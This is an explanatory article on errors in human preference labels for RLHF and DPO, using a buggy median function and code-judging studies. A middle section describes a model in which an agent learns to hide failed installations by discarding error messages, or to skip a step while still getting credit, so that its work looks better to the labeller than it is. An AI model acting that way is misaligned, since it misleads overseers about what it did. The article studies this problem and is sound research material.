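# Label errors in human preference data: how labellers who lack information misjudge answers, especially code, and what training does with the errors

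## How preference labels are made and what counts as an error

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further, or fine-tune it, so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this fine-tuning relies on human judgement. A person, called a labeller, compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. The record of that choice is a preference label, and a single model may depend on many thousands of them.

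Some of those choices are wrong because the labeller clicked the wrong button. Perhaps more often, the labeller did not see the difference that matters between the two answers, such as a bug that appears only when somebody runs the program or an invented citation that nobody looked up. The dataset usually holds only the choice, so nobody can tell from it whether the labeller chose carefully or without the necessary information.

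Take a user who asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Answer A is plain:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Answer B has a description and a neat comment:

```python
def median(xs):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    # Sort the values, then pick the one in the middle.
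    return sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]
```

Both functions correctly return 2 for the list [3,1,2]. The median of [1,2,3,4] is 2.5, halfway between the two middle values. Answer A returns 2.5 and answer B returns 3. A labeller who wants working code should choose A, but one in a hurry could easily choose B.

### From a choice to a trained model

Models are usually trained on such choices through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and gave them prompts that came mostly from its customers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers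 yields 36 preference labels. One misjudged answer can therefore produce several wrong labels. For example, a labeller who ranks the only broken program first out of nine records eight wrong comparisons.

These labellers had not written the prompts. OpenAI told them to infer what the user meant and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and Ouyang and colleagues accept that a labeller's guess may differ from what the user intended. OpenAI also changed its criteria for the better answer. It put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the right label for a given pair can change with the instructions.

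The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in this form:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

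Here $x$ is the prompt, $A \succ B$ means that the labeller prefers A to B, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer A, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the labeller has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A scores one point higher than B, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

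Nobody knows the true scores. Developers estimate them by adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making this loss small:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\phi$ denotes the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $r_\phi$ denotes its scores. $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose (the "winner") and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected (the "loser"). Suppose answer A is better, and the reward model currently scores it two points above answer B. A label in favour of A then contributes about 0.13 to the loss, while a mistaken label in favour of B contributes about 2.13 and so has a stronger effect on the scores. The formula has no separate term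 for the chance that the labeller overlooked something.

Finally developers train the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy. They look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from. No labeller takes part in this loop. The policy may write a median function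 that no person has ever looked at, and the reward model supplies the verdict.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that, for any score function $r$, the policy that maximises the expression above has a known form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

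$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in the difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

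$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still treats the labels as correct, as reward model training does.

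### Which labels are errors

If the true scores put A two points ahead, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 12% of choices will go to B. The formula does not represent the causes of those choices. Researchers often attribute them all to noise, but that term covers at least four different situations, only two of which involve a mistake.

A preference label is an error when it contradicts what the same labeller would choose under the stated criterion with full information and enough time. This definition covers slips, as when a labeller who has seen that B is broken means to choose A but hits the wrong key. It also covers judgements made without the needed information, as when the labeller never finds out what B returns for [1,2,3,4]. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014), a survey that predates RLHF for language models, lists insufficient information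 first among its sources of wrong labels and gives the example of medical cases in which the expert does not know some test results. It also lists expert mistakes, subjective tasks, and recording faults such as an accidental click. For preference labels, insufficient information should include missing knowledge, because a labeller who can see every character of answer B but does not know what `//` does is no better placed to judge it than one who cannot see the line.

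A difference of taste is not an error. If both functions are correct, and one labeller likes comments while another finds them clutter, neither would change their choice on learning more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair, and sorted samples of the disagreements by hand. More than three quarters involved things like length, format or a prompt with more than one sensible reading. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, and they note that such errors can be hard to detect. Because they sampled only disagreements, their method misses pairs on which the labellers all agree because they overlooked the same bug. The agreement rate, the share of items on which two labellers give the same label, has the same limit, since it measures consistency,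 not correctness. Ouyang and colleagues report a rate of 72.6% among their training labellers.

When two answers are equally good or equally bad, a labeller who must choose between them will choose more or less at random. The label carries no information about which answer is better, but it is not an error, because it doesn't contradict anything the labeller would say on reflection. For example, two answers are tied if both use B's faulty line and they differ only in their variable names. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a case from a public dataset, in which a user wants help with a running routine and both answers merely ask what kind the user has in mind. Across ten reward models trained on the same data in different orders, the average difference between the two answers' scores was 0.0027.

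The stored data are rarely enough to tell these cases apart. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that major public preference datasets either had one labeller per item or merged several opinions into one label. They object mainly because this erases legitimate differences of opinion, but it also erases clues about mistakes.

Label error is defined by what a labeller would have chosen with full information, which nobody can observe. One practical substitute is to have labellers review their own labels later. In *VariErr NLI*, by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), four people labelled 500 items in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote a short explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted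 as an error if none of those who had given it still endorsed their explanation. The labellers still endorsed 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations. This method catches slips and hasty readings while leaving room for honest disagreement. It works less well for missing knowledge, because a labeller who believes that the median is always one of the values in the list would probably endorse answer B a second time.

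### Random, systematic and instance-dependent error

Whether errors do lasting damage depends on their pattern as well as their number. Random errors are unrelated to the content of the answers. In the simplest case, every label has the same probability $\eta$ (eta) of being wrong, with $\eta$ below one half. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) explains that learning can still work because this noise doesn't change the expected ranking of candidate rules. A rule that is wrong on a share $R$ of pairs disagrees with the noisy labels on a share $\eta + (1-2\eta)R$. With $\eta = 0.2$, a rule that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that is wrong 30% of the time disagrees with 38%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, and the difference becomes clear with enough of them.

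The probability that a real labeller makes an error depends on the prompt and answers, and is usually higher on hard items. This is called instance-dependent noise. Diochnos gives the standard reason, which is that items close to the boundary between two classes can look very similar even though they belong on different sides. For example, two median functions may differ only on lists of even length. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes chance human slips, which are probably easy to fix, from noise on examples that people find hard to classify, which seems harder to fix. Frénay and Verleysen observe that the overall error rate may be close to zero even when errors are concentrated in one region of the data.

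Instance-dependent noise need not favour either answer, since a labeller facing a very hard pair may simply guess. A systematic error favours answers with a certain feature, such as tidy comments. Suppose labellers judge independently and each has a 30% chance of wrongly choosing answer B. A majority of three is then wrong 22% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 8%. Now suppose B's comments are persuasive enough to raise each labeller's chance of error to 60%. A majority of three is then wrong 65% of the time and a majority of eleven 75%, so extra labels make the wrong answer look better supported. Labels with a systematic error can still be informative. For instance-dependent noise, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that the error rates in the two directions add up to less than one for every item. If labellers choose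 the commented answer 60% of the time when it is broken, they meet this condition only if they reject it less than 40% of the time when it works. Labellers who cannot see the bug may choose it 60% of the time whether or not it works. The two error rates then add up to exactly one, and the labels give no information about which answer is correct.

### Why code is the useful test case

To count errors, researchers need a gold label, which is a reference judgement for checking the labeller's choice. For advice or a summary, the gold label usually comes from another person, who may miss the same mistakes. For code, it can often come from running the program. Researchers can run both median functions on a few hundred lists and compare the results with those of a trusted implementation. Answer A passes this test, but answer B fails on every list of even length unless the two middle values are equal.

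That exception shows that a gold label is only as reliable as the tests behind it. The list [3,1,2] does not distinguish the two answers, and neither does [1,2,2,3], even though its length is even. A reliable label also requires the request to have one clear meaning. Python's standard library includes `median_high`, which returns the larger of the two middle values, as answer B does, so answer B would have been right for a user who wanted that.

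Besides correctness, people also want code that they can read and change later, and sometimes they want it to be fast. If both answers pass every test, or both fail, the tests alone may give no reason to prefer either. B's comments are a real merit, and if its bug were fixed, a sensible labeller could prefer B without any test proving them wrong. Test results are therefore most convincing as evidence of a label error when one answer works, the other doesn't, and the labeller was told to put working code first.

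The comments in answer B are visible at a glance. To choose A for the right reason, a labeller has to do rather more:

- Know that the median of an even number of values is the mean of the middle two. Someone who remembers only "the middle value" will find that B's code matches the definition perfectly.
- Read enough Python to know that `//` divides and rounds down and that positions in a list start at zero, so that for four values B returns the third.
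- Distrust the successful test on [3,1,2], and think of trying a list of even length.
- Run both functions on that list, or work through them by hand, which takes time and, for the first option, somewhere to run code.
- Understand from the instructions that a wrong result outweighs good comments.

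## How a labeller judges what cannot be seen

A labeller who cannot work out what answer B returns for [1,2,3,4] still has to choose, so they guess. If they think tidy code usually works and answer B looks tidy, they will judge that it probably works. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models this kind of guessing mathematically and examines what RLHF learns from it. The paper mainly concerns partial observability, where the labeller sees only part of what the model did or caused. For example, a person who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up has often not seen the web pages the chatbot read.

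### How good the behaviour looks

In this model, a piece of behaviour is a sequence of states $s$, which is a complete record of what happened at each step. Every sequence has a return $G(s)$, its total value by the labeller's own standards. The labeller sees only some observations $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$, the probability they give to each possible sequence after seeing $o$. (This $B$ has nothing to do with answer B.) To judge $o$, they multiply the return of each possible sequence by its probability and add up the results:

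$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Their choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these expected returns as the scores. Leaving out a constant for how consistently the labeller picks the higher one, this gives

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big((\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')\big)$$

A developer who runs standard RLHF treats the same choice as a comparison of $G(s)$ with $G(s')$, as if the labeller had seen everything. Suppose that a given sequence always produces the same observations, $O(s)$. With unlimited labels, the choice probabilities reveal the difference between any two of the labeller's estimates, so the developer ends up with the following score, up to an added constant:

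$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = (\mathbf{B}G)(O(s))$$

$G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ measures how good the behaviour looks to the labeller, so two sequences that look the same get the same score, even if one succeeded and the other failed. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$, written $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$, but the labeller would want the one with the highest average true return, $J(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues argue that DPO has the same problem because it fits an implicit score to the same choices.

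### An empty log

In their first example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) has to install Nvidia graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The labeller sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, or it can try to install CUDA with normal logging, which records both success and failure. It can also add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA installation command to discard error messages. A successful installation then still appears in the log, but a failed one produces the same log as stopping after the drivers.

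Installing the drivers is worth 1 to the labeller, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $c$, because the labeller dislikes concealment. The total return is therefore 11 for success, 1 for stopping after the drivers, −4 for a visible failure and −4 − $c$ for a hidden one.

When the log mentions only the drivers, the labeller gives probability $p_{\mathrm{hide}}$ to a hidden failure and $1-p_{\mathrm{hide}}$ to the agent having stopped. Their estimate of the return is

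$$p_{\mathrm{hide}}(-4-c) + (1-p_{\mathrm{hide}})\cdot 1 = 1 - p_{\mathrm{hide}}(5+c)$$

A visible failure gets −4. Hiding the failure therefore looks better whenever

$$p_{\mathrm{hide}} < \frac{5}{5+c}$$

If $c$ is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the labeller has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before training stops favouring the trick. If the labeller dislikes concealment more, and $c$ is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. The threshold does not depend on the chance that the installation succeeds, because normal logging and the trick differ only when the installation fails.

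Suppose it succeeds half the time, $c$ is 1 and $p_{\mathrm{hide}}$ is 0.5. Normal logging then has an average return of 3.5, and the trick has 3.0. But a hidden failure looks like −2 to the labeller, so the trick appears to be worth 4.5. Training therefore selects the trick, and the labeller overestimates its return by 1.5 on average.

If the chance of success is below one third, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. Standard RLHF cannot teach it to do this, whatever the labeller believes, as long as the installation has some chance of success. An attempt with hidden errors produces the same log as stopping if it fails and a success message if it works, so it always looks better to the labeller than stopping. A very suspicious labeller changes only which wrong policy the agent learns. With a 10% chance of success and $p_{\mathrm{hide}}$ at 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but the labeller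 values it at −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 and the labeller values it correctly. The agent learns to openly attempt an installation that will probably fail, because if it stopped, the labeller would suspect it of having tried, failed and hidden the errors.

### A labeller who trusts too little

In the second example, the agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a library for numerical work. Default logging records only errors, so a successful installation prints nothing. The agent can add `--verbose` to print a long report that proves the installation worked, but the labeller would rather not read it. Leaving aside the value of Python, which is the same in every case, a success without the report is worth 5, a success with it is worth 5 − $c$, and a failure is worth −1.

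When the log ends after Python, the labeller gives probability $p_{\mathrm{default}}$ to a quiet success and the rest to the agent having stopped. Stopping therefore looks as if it is worth $5p_{\mathrm{default}}$. If the installation succeeds with probability $p$, verbose logging is worth $p(5-c)-(1-p)$, and the labeller can see that it is. Training selects verbose logging when

$$p_{\mathrm{default}} < \frac{p(6-c)-1}{5}$$

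With $p$ at 0.5 and $c$ at 1, the threshold is 0.3. A quiet installation is the best choice, with an average return of 2. A sceptical labeller with $p_{\mathrm{default}}$ at 0.1 estimates its return at −0.25, but correctly estimates the return of verbose logging at 1.5. The agent therefore learns to log verbosely, even though a quiet installation has the higher average return.

More trust doesn't solve the problem. If $p_{\mathrm{default}}$ is 0.9, stopping after Python looks worth 4.5, and the agent learns to skip NumPy and get credit for installing it. No value of $p_{\mathrm{default}}$ makes the quiet installation look best, because stopping leaves the same log as a quiet success without the risk of a visible failure.

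Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training an agent on the choices of a simulated labeller. The first threshold matched the results exactly, and the second matched in all but four settings. In those four, the agent used verbose logging, although the formula predicted that it would skip NumPy.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To describe these failures in general, Lang and colleagues separate the labeller's mistakes by direction. The overestimation error of a sequence is $E^+(s) = \max(0, G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)-G(s))$, and the underestimation error is $E^-(s) = \max(0, G(s)-G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s))$. A bar over the symbol denotes the average for a policy. They then define two failures of a policy relative to a reference policy:

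- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error $\bar E^+$ and a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The agent that hides error messages is an example.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error $\bar E^-$ but also a lower true return $J$. The agent with the verbose log is an example.

The paper counts better information as a failure here, and compares it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with a supervisor on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

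Their main theorem compares $\pi^*$, a policy with the highest true return, with $\pi^*_{\mathrm{obs}}$, a policy that looks best to the labeller, in cases where neither is best by both measures. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the labeller chooses according to the formula above, and that standard RLHF has unlimited comparisons. Under these conditions, $\pi^*_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$.

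The proof is short. For every sequence, $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\mathrm{obs}} - G$, so for every policy

$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The learned policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, so $\bar E^+$ must have gone up or $\bar E^-$ must have gone down.

The theorem classifies the damage but doesn't predict its size or frequency. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The categories are also rather broad. The agent that skips NumPy in front of a trusting labeller fits both, even though it has justified nothing, because it never leaves a success that the labeller might undervalue.

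### When the learner knows what the labeller believes

A natural remedy is to build the labeller's beliefs into training. If the developer knows $B(s\mid o)$, they can look for a return function whose *expected* values explain the labeller's choices, rather than assuming the labeller saw $s$. But several return functions may explain the choices equally well.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log with or without the trick. Suppose a labeller who sees a success message thinks it equally likely that the trick was or wasn't used. A learner can then infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the labeller's choices, which is 11. It could add 20 to the value of success with the trick, subtract 20 from the value of ordinary success, and still predict every choice correctly. A policy trained on those values would use the trick every time, and collecting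 more labels wouldn't help.

Lang and colleagues prove that two return functions lead to the same choices exactly when they differ by a constant plus some function $G'$ in

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

They call the set of functions in both $\ker \mathbf{B}$ and $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ the ambiguity. A function is in $\ker \mathbf{B}$ if its expected value under the labeller's belief is zero for every possible observation, so adding it to the return function changes none of the labeller's estimates. A function is in $\operatorname{im} \boldsymbol{\Gamma}$ if it can be obtained by adding up rewards for individual states, as every return function can in their model. If only the zero function meets both conditions, the labeller's choices determine the return function up to a constant.

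The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The labeller is unsure only about the log that ends after Python. A learner can work out what stopping there is worth by comparing the other logs, then use the labeller's choices about the unclear log to find the value of a quiet success. If $p_{\mathrm{default}}$ is 0.9 and the labeller values the unclear log at 4.5 more than stopping, a quiet success is worth 4.5/0.9, or 5, more than stopping.

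They tested this remedy on a very small scale. The learner received the exact choice probabilities of a simulated labeller for all 28 pairs of distinct sequences, fitted a reward to each state and computed the best policy for those rewards. The penalty $c$ was 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Labeller's belief | Standard RLHF | Learner that knows the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
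| CUDA, 50% | $p_{\mathrm{hide}}=0.5$ | hides errors | hides errors | installs with normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | $p_{\mathrm{hide}}=0.9$ | installs with normal logging | stops after drivers | stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | $p_{\mathrm{default}}=0.9$ | stops after Python | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | $p_{\mathrm{default}}=0.1$ | installs with verbose logging | installs quietly | installs quietly |

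Standard RLHF failed in all four cases. The learner that knew the labeller's beliefs found the best policy in three, failing in one of the two CUDA cases. That failure fits the theory, because the labeller's choices don't determine the value of the trick. The same ambiguity exists in the other CUDA case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's success to luck. The theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy cases.

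### How realistic the assumptions are

Outside a simulation, nobody has a table of the labeller's beliefs, so the beliefs have to be assumed. Lang and colleagues show that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a bounded error in the inferred returns. The bound depends on the belief matrix and can be loose if different observations lead to nearly the same beliefs. It doesn't help in the CUDA example, where even perfect knowledge of the beliefs is not enough to infer the returns.

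The model also keeps the labeller's beliefs fixed while the policy changes. Once the agent has learned to hide CUDA errors, it never stops after installing the drivers, so every log that mentions only the drivers conceals a failure. A labeller who knew this would set $p_{\mathrm{hide}}$ to 1, and the agent would gain nothing by hiding errors. More generally, if the labeller knows the policy exactly and updates their beliefs perfectly, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ equals $J$. Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, but labellers who judge the same model for weeks might learn some of its habits. The assumption of fixed beliefs would then somewhat overstate the problem.

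The theorem on the two failures requires deterministic observations. Random errors in what the labeller sees can be easier to correct than a consistent omission. In one of the paper's examples, two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the labeller sees the right one two times in three. Because the labeller allows for this, they value the two observations at 0 and 1. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true difference of 3. When the view always leaves out the same thing, the learner may have no information from which to recover the difference. This resembles the distinction between random and systematic error, except that the learner must also know how the labeller allows for the noise.

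Another assumption is that there is one labeller with fixed values. But developers hire many labellers, and some may well trust a clean log more than others do. Choices pooled from labellers with different beliefs generally don't fit the formula for any single belief matrix, even if all the labellers want the same thing.

Finally, real people do not calculate expected returns over every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues consider their model optimistic in this respect and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. Experiments with human evaluators before and after RLHF directly test whether a real language model trained by real people learns to look better than it is.

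### Reading preferences from mistaken choices

Before RLHF was applied to language models, researchers had already tried to infer what people want while allowing for what they don't know. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected to treating every departure from the best choice as random noise. Their program inferred a simulated person's preferences, beliefs and weakness for temptation together from the person's path through a small grid of restaurants.

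In one case, the person takes a route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. They may have taken the long way round to avoid a tempting doughnut shop, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed, in which case the meal is weak evidence that they like the cafe. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such walks, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that their program rated most plausible. In another case, the person chose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, because nearby doughnuts are hard to resist, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so this is not clearly a majority, but it shows that many people don't simply count choices.

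Preference labels have the same problem. A labeller who chooses answer B may value comments above correct results, or may want correct results and think B gives them. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner who sees only people's choices cannot infer both what they want and how they decide without further assumptions.

A labeller may see all of a program's code and still be unable to judge it, and an account based on hidden events describes this case rather awkwardly. Lang and Forré (2025) offer a model that fits it better in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as "correct" or "readable", instead of probabilities over entire sequences of events. The true return is the sum of the features actually present, each multiplied by its value to the labeller. The labeller's judgement uses the same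 values but the features they *believe* are present. The two can differ even if the labeller sees everything, for example when reading a mathematical proof that they aren't competent to check, which is the case Lang and Forré give.

If correct code is worth 10 and good comments are worth 2, then in the example of the two median functions, answer A is worth 10 and answer B only 2. A labeller who believes that both are correct values them at 10 and 12 and, under the Bradley-Terry model, chooses B 88% of the time. If the learner accounts for that belief, it can treat the label as evidence that comments are worth 2. The label gives no evidence about the value of correctness, because the labeller saw no difference in correctness between the answers. That evidence has to come from other pairs, in which the labeller does notice a bug.

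Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback uniquely determines the return function. This holds, for instance, if the labeller's beliefs across all observations linearly span every combination of features that can occur. If a labeller believes every program they see is correct, the learner cannot tell from their labels how much they care about correctness. Even with a complete model, the learner needs some way to know that answer B is broken.

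Since nobody can list the features in a labeller's head, Lang and Forré accept a substitute for the true model if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, hoping that a linear map can translate these into human concepts. Their work is theoretical, and they describe this step as a preliminary proposal.

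### Beliefs about what the model can do

A labeller may also have to guess what the model will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff route is better for a perfect driver. If a labeller prefers it because they expect perfect driving, but the trained car drives poorly, it may go over the edge.

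In Dandekar and colleagues' model, the labeller scores each action by how much it would help an agent with the ability the labeller assumes. Suppose the labeller's value for one action differs by $\delta$ from its value under the beliefs that would lead to the best trained policy. They prove that the resulting loss in return is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an error of 1 reduces the return by at most 10. The proof assumes that labellers compare single steps, that the labels contain no random error, and that the policy follows all of them.

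They also ran a simulation on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and two cliff squares, in which the agent took some of its actions at random. When half its actions were random, the average return was −7.4 if the simulated labeller assumed the correct rate and −10.9 if it assumed only 10%. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was 10% random actions, where the average return was 3.1 if the labeller assumed no random actions and 1.5 if it assumed the correct rate.

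Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's choices depend on such beliefs by asking participants to compare 15 pairs of videos from a driving simulator. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious style of driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis covered 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and balancing of the groups, and used only answers given with extreme confidence. It is therefore uncertain how much these beliefs affect ordinary labelling.

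## Why people misjudge code

A labeller who compares the two median functions can read all the code in both, but has to work out from it how the functions behave on untested lists. That takes knowledge that the code does not contain.

### What a correct verdict requires

A labeller who doesn't know what a program is supposed to do will compare it with their own idea of the task. For example, they may distrust an answer that returns 2.5 because all the inputs are whole numbers. Experienced people make similar mistakes when they misread a request. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a task that involved counting lower-case letters with odd character codes. All three developers who judged a pair of solutions overlooked the word "lower-case" and preferred the wrong solution.

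The labeller also has to run the program, on a computer or in their head. Otherwise they will probably judge the code by what it seems to be for. Answer B has a comment about picking the value in the middle, followed by a sort and a division by two, which is roughly what a reader expects to find. *CoSQA+* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes another example of code that looks right. Somebody had searched the web for Python code that checks whether a folder exists and creates it if it doesn't. One candidate function contains both the check and the command to create a folder. But when a test called it with `test_folder/sub_folder`, it didn't create the inner folder, because it skips the last part of any path. Whether that is an error depends on the function's purpose. Its input is named `file_path`, so the programmer may have expected the last part to be a file name, in which case skipping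 it is correct.

Running code reveals a fault only if the input triggers it. Testing answer B on more lists of odd length will probably just make the labeller feel more certain, and an empty list doesn't help either, because both functions crash on it. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, one of two programs was wrong only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell the programs apart. Students in an experiment on RLHF also judged programs with a few simple tests.

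If the code calls a library, the labeller needs to know what the library does. Suppose answer B consisted of a call to Python's `median_high`. Labellers who had never used that function would have to judge it mostly by its name, which contains the word they are looking for, "median". They might also miss the difference between `sorted(xs)`, which makes a new list, and `xs.sort()`, which reorders the user's own list. Both lead to the same median, but `xs.sort()` causes an error only when another part of the program relies on the original order.

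That other part of the program is usually missing from a comparison task. If the function always receives three sensor readings, answer B never fails. If the program uses the median to look up a matching row in a table, answer A may fail, because no row contains 2.5. A labeller who sees only the function has to assume an ordinary use for it, and other labellers may well assume different ones.

Judging speed and security takes more specialised knowledge. In theory, sorting a long list to find its middle value does more work than necessary, and a labeller who has learned this may prefer an answer that avoids sorting. But that answer could well be slower if it is written in plain Python, because Python's built-in sort runs as optimised compiled code. Security is harder to judge by running the code. Suppose a median function reads its list from a web form with `eval`, a Python command that runs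 whatever text it receives. The function would return the right median for every list of numbers, but it would also let a visitor run commands on the server. A labeller who doesn't know that `eval` is dangerous will notice only that the function works.

### What developers missed in CodePrefBench

Liu and colleagues measured how often developers get such judgements right. Their benchmark, CodePrefBench, contains 1,219 pairs of programs in which one is better by a measurable standard, and another 145 pairs that record developers' general preferences. They left out pairs without a clear winner. The gold labels come from three sources:

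- *Correctness* (660 pairs): a human-written reference solution against a model's solution that failed an extensive set of tests.
- *Efficiency* (352 pairs): two correct solutions, compared by the number of processor instructions they need on demanding inputs.
- *Security* (207 pairs): a program with a weakness found by a static analyser, which searches code for known risky patterns without running it, against a version that GPT-4o had repaired and the analyser accepted.

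The team had 18 software developers. Two thirds had a degree in computer science, about 95% had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated their Python as advanced. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, with 6.8 minutes for correctness and about 9 for the other two criteria. Liu and colleagues estimate that three judgements cost $6.10 per pair, based on California's minimum wage.

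The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores count each tie as half right, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. Since Liu and colleagues also report how much of each score is uncertain because of ties, it is possible to work out the shares of right, tied and wrong verdicts:

| Criterion | Right | Tied | Wrong | Score | Right among untied pairs |
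|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% | 93% |
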